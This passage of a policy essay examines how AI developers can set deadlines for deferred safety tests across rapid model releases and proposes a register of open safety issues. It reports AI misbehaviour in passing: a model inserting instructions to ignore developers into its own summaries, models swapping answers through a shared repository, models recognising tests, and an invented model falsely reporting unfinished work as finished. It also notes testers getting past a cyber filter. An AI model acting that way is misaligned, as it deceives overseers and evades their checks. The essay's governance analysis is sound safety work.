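| Outside detection | GAO exposed the Navy's expired certificates, but NRC inspectors missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse | Good evidence that it can find neglected problems |
| Operations stop by default | After 2017 the Navy limited ships to missions for which they held certificates | Evidence that it changes behaviour, but not of how many accidents it prevents |
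| Work under way before the exception begins | Drugs whose trials were already running at approval took half as long to convert | Suggestive, because companies may start early on their best drugs |
| Outside consent to an extension | NASA headquarters signed the 1983 waiver, and the NRC agreed to the delay at Davis-Besse | Mixed |
| Periodic review | State sunset reviews cleared a backlog and then became routine | Some evidence of early benefits that fade |
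| Staggered expiry dates | Quandt recommends them to keep reviews demanding | Plausible |
| Protected reporting | Davis-Besse had a programme with several weaknesses | Plausible, but a programme on paper is not enough |
| Heavier penalties for concealment | FirstEnergy's came years later | Plausible |

Accidents are too rare to show quickly whether protected reporting or heavier penalties work. An organisation could instead measure how complete its register is. Suppose the register lists 60 open problems, and independent testers who have not seen it find 20, of which 15 are already listed. If the testers' findings are typical, the register contains about three quarters of the problems, so the total is about 80. Testers tend to find the more obvious problems, which staff are also more likely to have logged, so the total is probably higher. Repeating the exercise after tightening a deadline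 would show whether people had begun to leave more problems off the register.

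## What a deadline should be counted in when models are replaced quickly

Suppose an AI developer releases model A on day 0 with one safety test still to run, and gives itself 90 days to run it. On day 45 it replaces A with model B. Nobody has run the test on B either, so staff open a new 90-day deferral, due on day 135. Model C arrives on day 90 and model D on day 135, each with a new deferral. After a year the developer has released nine models and run the test on none of them, yet it has never missed a deadline or asked for an extension.

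A deadline never runs out if its clock restarts with each release and the next release always comes before the limit is reached. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, and announced Fable 5.2 another 69 days later. A 90-day limit that restarted each time would not have run out once between June and early December. Nothing suggests that Anthropic resets its deadlines this way.

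A developer has to decide what unit to count the deadline in and what the exception applies to. In the example, 90 days would have been a real limit if it had applied to the missing test instead of to model A. The unit still matters, because models can change a lot or a little in 90 days.

### Days, releases and use

Calendar days suit work that takes about as long for one model as for another, such as writing up finished tests, and nobody can dispute whether the date has passed. But the amount of progress in a fixed period varies. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines pretraining loss, the error OpenAI's models make when predicting unseen text after pretraining, the first stage of training. This loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At those rates, it fell as much in 90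 days in 2026 as it had in 21 months before.

The comparison probably overstates the change in what models can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that improvement in capability scores did not speed up to the same degree. Even so, a company that still uses the 90-day limit it set in 2024 may now be accepting much more change during each deferral.

A deadline counted in releases arrives sooner when the developer releases models faster. If the test on model A is due before the next release, the developer has to run it by day 45. But the developer must first decide what counts as a release. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* analyses the pace of AI progress in several ways, one of which counts only the main numbered releases and leaves out minor variants. A developer that followed the same rule could ship a large update as a preview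 without bringing the deadline closer. If every variant counts, staff will repeat tests after trivial changes. Models that only employees use may never count.

For hazards that grow with exposure, a deadline is better counted in use, as airlines already do when they count some repair limits in flights. Suppose a filter fails to block harmful help in one of every ten million requests. A limit of 100 million requests then caps the expected number of failures at ten, whether the product reaches the limit in five days or in a hundred. But a few hundred employees sending an internal model 10,000 requests a day would take 27 years to reach the same limit, even though an internal model with access to the company's code and training systems may be more dangerous than a public chatbot.

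Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) bases some requirements on the kind of use instead of the amount. One of its thresholds covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic must also include in its next Risk Report any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The developer can measure it precisely and plan it in advance, so it is a good unit for deadlines during a training run. Staff can schedule a test for the halfway point, or stop at a set total until a safeguard is ready. A much larger run is also a good reason to test again.

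A deadline counted in raw compute works badly between models, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that from 2023 to 2025 the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Earlier research had put the figure at about three. At threefold a year, a developer that never enlarged its training runs would take 15 months to make progress equivalent to quadrupling its compute. At sixteenfold it would take six months, and at sixtyfold four. These estimates concern how much less compute later models need to match an existing capability, which may differ from progress at the frontier. On any of them, though, the developer's models would improve while a deadline counted in raw compute came no closer.

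Anthropic's own figures support this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss since its early models and discussed how to limit the pace of AI development. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, gives its passage on compute. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations. Algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capability, and Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in one run.

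A deadline set at "the next model above 10²⁶ operations" might never arrive, because algorithmic progress lets developers train equally capable models with less compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use that number to define the models they cover, and Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers. A lower threshold would cover more models now, but algorithmic progress would make it outdated too.

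### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic tried to account for better algorithms with a measure called Effective Compute. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model has K times the Effective Compute of an older one if its improvement on relevant tasks equals what K times the older model's training compute would have produced. A better algorithm therefore brings a deadline counted in Effective Compute closer, even if the training run is no larger.

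From October 2024 until the company rewrote it in February 2026, Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment of any model "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment. A model met that test if its Effective Compute had risen fourfold or if it had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and other improvements made after pretraining. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect. The officer in charge of the policy could order an assessment sooner, and staff would ideally finish an assessment within about a month of reaching the trigger.

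This rule was strong because it compared each new model with the last one that had been fully assessed. Suppose Anthropic had fully assessed model A, and each later model had 1.5 times the Effective Compute of the one before. The next four models would have 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and 5.1 times A's Effective Compute, so the fourth would need a full assessment. If each model were compared only with the one before it, the ratio would always be 1.5 and a full assessment would never fall due. The shuttle's managers made that kind of comparison when they judged O-ring damage against the last flight they had accepted.

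Effective Compute was hard to measure. Anthropic called this an open research question and said it might replace the metric. Its current policy relies instead on the company's view of whether a model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Small gains still count cumulatively, because each model is compared with those already analysed, not just with the latest release. But neither outsiders nor Anthropic's staff can check the trigger against a number any more.

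### Measured capability

A deadline based on capability should track the danger most closely, if capability is measured well. One candidate measure is pretraining loss, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued for comparing developers by it. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based on loss and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. These limits would not lapse with time, whereas an expiry date arrives whether or not anyone has done the safety work.

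A developer could likewise require a deferred test before any model with a loss below 0.70 goes into use. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best internal model had a loss of 0.732 in November 2026, and at that year's rate of improvement the company would reach 0.70 in about 75 days. The deadline would come sooner if progress sped up and later if it slowed.

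Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that accounts for much of a model's skill. Each company also measures loss on its own data, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. The capability index combines many tests, and a higher score is better. The table uses figures that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's essay.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
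|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have required the test for GPT-4.5 but not for o3, which was more capable. Moving from one Sonnet model to the other would not have brought the deadline any closer.

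A developer can also easily make a model's loss look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model could do without the letter "Z", which would make it predict ordinary text badly and seem less advanced than it was. Kaplan argues that a combined capability index is harder to manipulate, because a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the scores. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, describes why loss is also hard to compare between companies: Anthropic splits text into more pieces per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per piece. This matters little for a developer's own deadlines if the developer keeps the test data and method fixed.

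A deadline counted in capability index points has gaps too, because it can miss internal models. Suppose Anthropic had deferred a test when it released Fable 5, which scored 169.9, and had made it due after a rise of ten points. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 in November, so the test would still not be due. But Anthropic also had internal models that scored 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. If the deadline counted internal models, the test would have been due two months before Fable 5.2 came out.

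An average can also hide a jump in one dangerous skill, and tests stop being useful once models do too well on them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the capabilities most relevant to automating AI research were becoming harder to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* describes the consequence for release decisions, which developers justify partly by showing that a model's risk is below some upper bound. A test that every model passes can't establish that bound. A deadline counted in measured capability gains would also stop advancing at that point, when it was most needed.

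No single measure covers all these cases, but a developer can set several deadlines and use whichever comes first. For example, a test might be due after 90 days, at the next numbered release, or after a five-point rise in the capability of any model that staff or customers use. The 90-day limit would cover periods when nobody could measure capability, and the capability limit would cover sudden jumps. Anthropic's older policy combined its two triggers this way.

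### What the exception attaches to

The narrowest unit for a deadline is one set of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. Staff can say exactly which model they tested and repeat the test on it later. This unit works well for a fault that arose in one training run, if the developer withdraws the model, but much less well for a missing test, because nobody knows whether the next model would pass.

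Attaching the exception to a model family catches faults that come from shared training. Google followed this logic when it promised one technical report per family. But outsiders often cannot tell which models are related. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that Fable 5.2 was a further-trained version of Fable 5, not a model built from a new pretraining run. The developer knows how its models are related and could record each model's parent in its register.

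Two models from different families could learn the same fault from the same training task, and even a correct family tree would not show this shared cause. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise. Kaplan warns that intensive training can amplify bad behaviour if the reward in even one of them is badly designed, and links some recently reported alignment incidents to damaged environments. When a fault comes from a shared task, the finding should stay open for every model trained on that task.

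Some hazards depend on the whole deployed system, including the model's tools, filters and computation budget per task. This problem arose with GPT-5.4 Pro and Deep Think. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that it is growing because some models now keep improving when they get more computation per task than they ever used in training. A test at the old budget is weak evidence of how the system will behave at the new one. If an exception applies to the deployed system, raising the budget or adding internet access should reopen it, even though the weights are the same.

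The broadest option is to attach the exception to the hazard itself, such as customers getting past the filter that blocks help with biological weapons. The exception then covers every model behind that filter. Anthropic's Risk Reports already work much like this, since they assess the remaining risk from each threat across the company's models. Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. It must also review decisions to use riskier internal models that were introduced and retired between two reports, so that short-lived models are covered too.

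A hazard can be defined so broadly that nobody could ever close it. An entry for "cyberattack risk" would stay on a register permanently, and people would stop reading it. "An outside tester can get past the cyber filter in under 20 hours" is narrow enough to test and still applies when the developer replaces the model.

### How laws decide whether a model is new

The same question determines which models legally need a new report. California's SB 53 requires reports for new frontier models and "substantially modified" versions of existing ones, but it does not define "substantially modified". A developer could argue that no single update in a series of small ones was substantial, unless it had to compare the latest version with the last one it reported on.

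SB 53 counts the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting one large training run into several small ones. But Anthropic's figures also include the later training, as backslashN notes, so some of the company's 2026 models may fall outside the reporting duty however much they changed.

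The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model's life as beginning with its main pretraining run. If the same company trains the model further, the result is still the same model, even after release. Under this rule, the developer in the opening example has no basis for restarting the clock if B is a further-trained version of A. Another company that modifies the model generally becomes responsible for a model of its own only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Like other compute thresholds, the one-third rule can miss changes that matter for safety, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training.

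The EU's code of practice lets a company do less testing if a new model is "similarly safe" to a reference model. The reference model must generally have undergone the full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference that would raise the risk. Under these conditions, the developer in the opening example could not use model A to justify less testing of model B, because A had never been given the test.

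### The opening example under three rules

The table follows the deferred test from model A, with a 90-day limit and a new model every 45 days.

| Rule | Day 45, when B replaces A | Day 90, when C replaces B |
|---|---|---|
| The exception ends with the model | B gets a new deferral, due on day 135 | C gets a new deferral, due on day 180 |
| The successor inherits the exception | B takes over the deferral, still due on day 90 | The test is due |
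| The exception stays with the hazard | The deferral now covers B, still due on day 90 | The test is due, and only a result for the current model closes it |

If the exception ends with the model, the developer can avoid the test for as long as it keeps replacing models this quickly. Requiring the next model to inherit the exception, with its original deadline, prevents this. But the developer could meet that deadline by testing B on day 80, close the item when B passes, and release C to customers ten days later without testing it.

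Attaching the exception to the hazard closes that gap, but a slow test can make the rule impossible to meet. If a developer replaces a model after 45 days, a 60-day test that begins at release will finish 15 days too late. Starting the test 30 days before release, on a nearly final version, would give a result 15 days before the model is replaced. The developer could also release models less often, or show that an earlier result still applies. The conditions in the EU code would be a reasonable standard for judging whether it does, provided that somebody records the argument and the earlier result.

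The hazard rule therefore seems the best default for missing tests and for findings that could recur. Ending an exception when the model is replaced is adequate for a fault that staff have traced to one set of weights, as long as nobody still uses those weights. Developers often keep older models available after releasing a new one, so a model should count as replaced only once it has been withdrawn.

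### When the new model has fixed the problem

If a new model inherits its predecessor's open findings, it may be unfairly delayed over a fault it doesn't have, such as misleading users. Developers often train a new model partly to correct the last one. Staff would also have to retest every open finding on every new model, which comes to 192 retests a year with 24 open findings and eight new models.

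A retest can show that the fault has gone, and it usually takes less work than finding the fault did because staff already know what to look for. Many tests run automatically, so a developer could repeat them for every model and save the expensive ones, such as trials with human participants, for larger jumps in capability. If a new model passes, staff close the finding for that model and record the result in the register, so the closure rests on evidence rather than on an assumption that new training fixed the problem.

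But a pass can mislead if the model recognises the test. Anthropic ran an automated alignment audit on four recent models. 机器之心 reports scores of 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower means less misaligned behaviour. Fable 5.2 did best, but it also showed the most awareness of being tested, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Before closing a finding about deception, a developer should want more than a better score on the same test, for example a new test that the model is less likely to recognise and a period of monitoring in real use.

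## A register of open safety issues at an AI developer

A finding can stay open after a developer replaces a model only if someone keeps a list that covers both models. No frontier developer is known to publish such a list. Developers do track some open issues, and researchers have proposed several tools they could use to build a register.

### What developers already track

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a procedure for cases in which its models misbehave. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that any employee may flag a case for safety and alignment staff to review. OpenAI says it will disclose a case within six business days if the case is ready to publish, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases take longer, and OpenAI may hold back details for legal or security reasons.

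The limits that Fried and Sabin describe set deadlines for disclosing safety issues to the public, but not for fixing them. In one of six cases that OpenAI disclosed that day, an unreleased model had added instructions to its own working summaries, including directions to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. These limits set no date by which later models must have stopped adding such instructions.

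Under its governance framework, OpenAI also records why a model's remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. The acceptance could be treated as expiring when one of those conditions occurs. After an incident, staff may hold a review to deal with "open action items", which suggests that they keep some list of unfinished work. Anthropic has tracked missing techniques in its tests since 2024, and disclosed the gaps it found that year in an internal report on its models' capabilities.

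### What researchers and standards bodies have proposed

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest published proposal. It proposes that developers keep a central risk register that all employees can consult. Each entry would give the risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, the measurements that track it, and an action plan with a timeline. But each entry covers a whole risk, such as AI-enabled cyberattacks, and a risk that broad may never go away. The proposed fields do not include an expiry date, a count of extensions or a test for closure.

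Other industries use a similar tool, the hazard log, to track the dangers they must reduce. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) explains that an organisation can link the log to a tracking system that assigns work on each unacceptable hazard.

General standards offer less detail. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. It recommends that organisations track risks and document those that remain. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires organisations to correct any failure to meet its requirements and record what they did. Both are for organisations of every kind, so neither sets a deadline for a frontier developer to finish a weapons test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that existing standards and AI safety practices are not enough on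 their own. It lists how to make documentation reduce risk, and not just increase transparency, as an unsolved problem.

A safety case can list "defeaters", which are reasons its argument for safety might be wrong. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives each defeater a status and a severity. One open defeater is that a company might not detect its security staff using AI agents in ways it has forbidden. It has moderate severity, and a further safeguard could resolve it. Another, which more evidence cannot settle, is that working with AI agents may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. Neither entry has an owner or a date.

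*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that for safety-critical systems, someone should assess, communicate and accept each remaining risk. Google DeepMind had identified several important defeaters itself but still expected its safety case to hold in the near future, so the reviewers had to assume that the company considered the remaining risks acceptable.

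Other proposals help outsiders report problems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers said they needed to know the model, its version, and how and where the person had accessed it. Most forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to open-ended fields. The paper's own system, also called FLARE-AI, lets a person send one standard report to several developers and databases. A developer would still need its own register to track the problem until it is fixed.

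### The fields of a record

The design below combines these proposals with lessons from other industries. No developer is known to use it in this form, and its time limits are illustrative. The table lists the fields of a record, with an example entry from an invented developer about to release a model called Heron 4.

| Field | What it holds | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement unmet | The exact rule and its source | Company framework: skilled testers should need at least 40 hours to get past the cyber filter |
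| Affected systems | Every model, version and access route, including internal ones | Heron 4 on the website, through the programming interface and in internal use |
| Evidence | Results, the version tested, and when the problem arose and was found | Outside testers got past the filter in 12 hours, six days before release |
| Compensating measure | The temporary precaution and how staff check that it works | Staff review suspicious accounts within an hour, and a weekly drill tests them |
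| Owner | The person who must resolve the issue | Head of safeguards engineering |
| Approver | The person outside the product team who accepted the delay | Head of the risk office |
| Expiry date | The current date, with the original beside it | Day 30 |
| Extensions used | How many, for how long and why | None |
| Closure test | The result that will close the entry | New testers fail to get past the filter in 40 hours, on every model in use |

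Staff should set the closure test when they open the entry, because an owner with three days left has a reason to prefer an easier test. The evidence should show both when the problem arose and when staff noticed it, since they may notice it long afterwards. Fried and Sabin date the earliest of the six OpenAI incidents to October, while OpenAI describes them all as behaviour observed in the previous six months. If both are right, OpenAI took more than four months to notice the October incident.

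Nine fields could deter someone who has just found a problem. Longpre and colleagues found that people who report flaws want short forms, while those who receive the reports want detail. Their own form requires only six fields and shows others when relevant. At a developer, the finder could describe the problem, the evidence and the affected systems, and leave the other fields to the staff who run the register. For problems found after release, the time limit should start with that first report, so that a slow evaluation doesn't postpone the deadline. For problems found before release, such as the weak cyber filter, it should start on release day, when the exception takes effect.

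### Severity, approval and a cap

| Category | Meaning | Time limit | Extension | Default at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Could contribute to a catastrophe, and no temporary measure adequately contains it | None | None | No release, or immediate withdrawal |
| High | Could contribute to a catastrophe if the compensating measure failed | 30 days | Once, up to 30 days | Restricted access |
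| Moderate | Could cause serious but limited harm | 90 days | Once, up to 30 days | No further release |

The Critical category reflects a rule that some companies have already accepted. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers under the EU's code must judge whether risks are acceptable before they proceed, and act immediately if the risks are unacceptable. The other two categories are for problems that a developer considers tolerable for a while.

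Because the category determines the consequences of a late repair, owners will be tempted to choose a low one. Anthropic gave a similar reason for rewriting its safety policy in 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old thresholds triggered very costly safeguards, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them. To limit this problem, the approver could rate each entry before seeing the owner's rating. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case suggest the same order for judging remaining risk.

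The approver should not work for the product team, for the same reason that NASA's investigators wanted an independent authority over waivers. Campos and colleagues recommend a chief risk officer who advises and challenges the managers responsible for each risk but owns none of them. Internal auditors would report separately to the board. The approver also needs enough power to refuse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that OpenAI's leaders lose the ability to override its Safety Advisory Group. In this design, the approver could grant one extension, and only the board's safety committee could allow more time after that.

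A cap on the total number of open items would deal with accumulation, which time limits on single entries do not fully prevent. If the cap is 12 and 11 entries are open, a release that would add three has to wait until staff have closed two. The cap should block releases but never new entries, because otherwise a full register would give staff a reason to leave a problem out. Teams could still merge several problems into one entry to stay under the cap, so an auditor should check for this.

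A count also gives a trivial gap the same weight as a grave one. Campos and colleagues suggest treating the total risk that a developer may accept as a budget to divide among its models' capabilities. A register could likewise give each entry a share of the budget. That would be better in principle, but it depends on risk estimates that developers cannot yet make reliably. A simple count, with a lower cap for High entries, is harder to manipulate.

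### What happens at expiry

Both default consequences have precedents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing tests had missed but that appeared when some employees began using a model built for long tasks. The company paused access, built new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. In September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in words quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

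In both cases OpenAI had to decide to stop. Under the register, access would narrow or the next release would be delayed unless an authorised person acted before the deadline. Restrictions also have drawbacks. For example, people who defend computer networks may need the same cyber skills that attackers want, so the restricted version should remain available to verified defenders. An entry under restriction would stay open and count towards the cap, which prevents the restriction from becoming the permanent solution unnoticed.

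### An invented release

Suppose the invented developer releases Heron 4 on day 0 with three entries open.

Entry 1 is an unfinished trial of how much the model helps novices with dangerous biology. The approver rates the entry High and requires the biology filter to run at its widest setting, which blocks some harmless questions. Staff finish the trial on the released version on day 22 and find that the model gives novices no significant help. The approver checks the results and closes the entry on day 26.

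Entry 2, also rated High, is the weak cyber filter from the table of fields. On day 29 the owner shows that a stronger filter is nearly ready, and the approver grants the only extension, to day 60. New testers get past the stronger filter in 25 hours, better than 12 but short of the required 40. On day 60 the developer's systems automatically limit the model's advanced cyber functions to verified defenders.

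Entry 3 records that the model reported unfinished work as finished on 6% of long tasks, above the company's limit of 2%. The approver rates this Moderate. The entry can be closed when every model in use does this on at most 4 of 500 new tasks. Until then, users get a log of the model's actual steps.

On day 50 the developer replaces Heron 4 with Heron 4.1, and the open entries carry over with their dates unchanged. Staff attach a comparison to entry 1 showing that Heron 4.1 does no better than Heron 4 on biology tests, so the approver accepts the earlier trial for the new model.

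On day 82 the owner of entry 3 asks to close it, citing a test with 3 failures in 500 tasks. According to the record, staff ran that test on Heron 4 on day 45. The approver refuses because Heron 4.1 had further training that could have changed how it reports its work, and nobody has compared the two models on this point. A new test will take ten days, so the approver grants the entry's one extension, to day 104.

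| Entry | Day 0 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biology trial | Open, due day 30 | Closed on day 26 | Closed, with a comparison covering Heron 4.1 |
| 2. Weak cyber filter | Open, due day 30 | Extended, due day 60 | Open, access restricted since day 60 |
| 3. False reports of finished work | Open, due day 90 | Open, due day 90 | Closure refused, extended to day 104 |
| Total open | 3 | 2 | 2 |

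If Heron 4.1 fails the new test, the developer can keep selling it after day 104 but cannot release its successor. This does little for current users, who would still have a model that misreports its work. The restriction is suitable only because the entry is Moderate and users can check the model's work using the log.

### Who may read the register

| Readers | What they see | Main benefit | Main weakness |
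|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Full entries, without instructions for attacks | The people who can fix a problem know about it | The company checks itself |
| Auditors and regulators | Full entries and every past change | They can notice early closures and low ratings | They need time and technical skill |
| The public | Counts, ages and broad types of issue | Outsiders can follow trends | Nobody outside can check the entries |

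Anthropic already divides its readers in a similar way. According to Williams and Freund, staff with regular clearance receive unredacted Risk Reports, while the public gets a redacted version. An independent reviewer must check the redactions only if a model is extremely capable and the company considers the report significantly redacted. Otherwise the company alone decides what to remove. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the company's choice of reviewer.

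On day 90, a public summary of the Heron entries could report that the developer had opened three, closed one after a passing test, extended two and restricted access for one. It should list repairs separately from risks that the company has decided to accept, so that readers don't mistake a total that fell because risks were accepted for progress. Readers would have little reason to trust the totals unless an auditor had compared them with the full entries.

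### Objections to keeping and sharing a register

A company's lawyers may worry that a register proves the company knew about a danger. An extended High entry could be damaging in court if the filter then failed. This is a real risk, and it may lead people to write vaguely or not at all. But emails and test results can show the same thing even if there is no register. The EU code's reporting deadlines also start when a company becomes aware of an incident, and the company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A dated entry therefore helps show whether the company reported promptly. The entry should include the original test results, since a lawyer can soften a summary more easily than a measurement.

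A detailed list of weaknesses would also help an attacker. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws OpenAI finds in other organisations' software, provides for internal records but avoids public trackers by default. A developer could likewise keep its register internal by default and store working attack methods separately, where only the few people repairing the flaws can access them.

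AI models might read the register themselves, which is a less familiar security problem. A misaligned model that read an entry about a weak monitor would learn how to avoid detection. Fried and Sabin describe an incident in which OpenAI's models used an internal software repository as a message board to swap answers between training samples that should have been separate. Developers should therefore keep the register out of training data and away from the models it covers, which limits how far they can use AI to maintain it.

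Full register entries could reveal unreleased models or unusual training methods to competitors. This is a good reason to keep those details from the public, but a weaker reason to keep flaws from other developers, because the same attack often works on several companies' models and the others may need to fix it too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have agreed to share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, although Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found that details of how the agreement is used were unclear. A company that records its problems honestly may also look worse than a rival that records few. Publishing totals would add to this problem unless auditors also estimated how complete each register was.

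Uncertain tests make strict closure rules harder to justify. The closure test for entry 3 allows 4 failures in 500 tasks because a model that fails on 2% of tasks would have only about a 3% chance of passing. But a model that fails on 1% would pass only about 44% of the time, so the developer would probably have to hold back a model that met its standard. Here the developer can largely solve the problem by paying for a longer test. A test of 2,000 tasks that allows 28 failures would be equally strict with the 2% model, while the 1% model would pass about 97% of the time.

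More testing doesn't remove every doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes doubts about evidence from "contextual" doubts, which concern outside conditions a developer cannot control. Monitoring a model in use can help with the contextual ones. If no test could close an entry, as with unforeseeable changes in employees' behaviour, the company should record it as an accepted risk with a review date. A year would be a reasonable maximum wait before the review. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the same limit for a company's risk assessment under the code, with earlier reviews if there are concerns about the company's framework or whether the company is following it.

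Keeping the register should take little work. Suppose a developer opens 48 entries a year, and each takes two hours to write, three to approve and eight to check before closure. That comes to 624 hours, or a little over a third of one employee's working year. The repairs and tests would take much longer, but the developer is already obliged to do them. Delayed releases would probably cost far more than the paperwork, but they are why owners take the dates seriously.

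### No agreed list of what must work

An airline starts from an approved design in which everything must work, and the minimum equipment list states the exceptions. AI developers have no comparable starting point. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that other industries derive their safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which frontier AI does not yet have. Developers' own frameworks differ on risk levels, thresholds, testing frequency and safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

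As a result, a developer largely decides for itself what goes in the first field of each record. If one company requires its filter to withstand 40 hours of attack and another has no such rule, the same weak filter would be an open entry only in the first company's register. Judging the companies by the length of their registers would favor the one with fewer rules.

A developer can also shorten its register by changing a rule. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind promised in its earlier safety framework that a safety case "will be updated", but wrote in the 2025 version only that it "may be updated if deemed necessary". A missing update could have been an open entry under the earlier wording but might not be one under the later wording.

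Until the industry has a common list of requirements, a developer could start its own with its legal duties, its published promises and the tests it has run on earlier models. It would publish the list with each release and give a reason for anything it removed. An entry opened under an old rule would stay open until it passed its closure test or the approver accepted the risk by name.

Even a careful list would miss failures that nobody had anticipated, like those that made OpenAI pause access to its long-running model. Specialists can consider in advance what happens if each part of an aircraft fails, because the parts are known, but a developer may not know that a model can misbehave in a certain way until it does. The register therefore has to include findings that break no written rule, and somebody must then decide whether to add a rule covering them.
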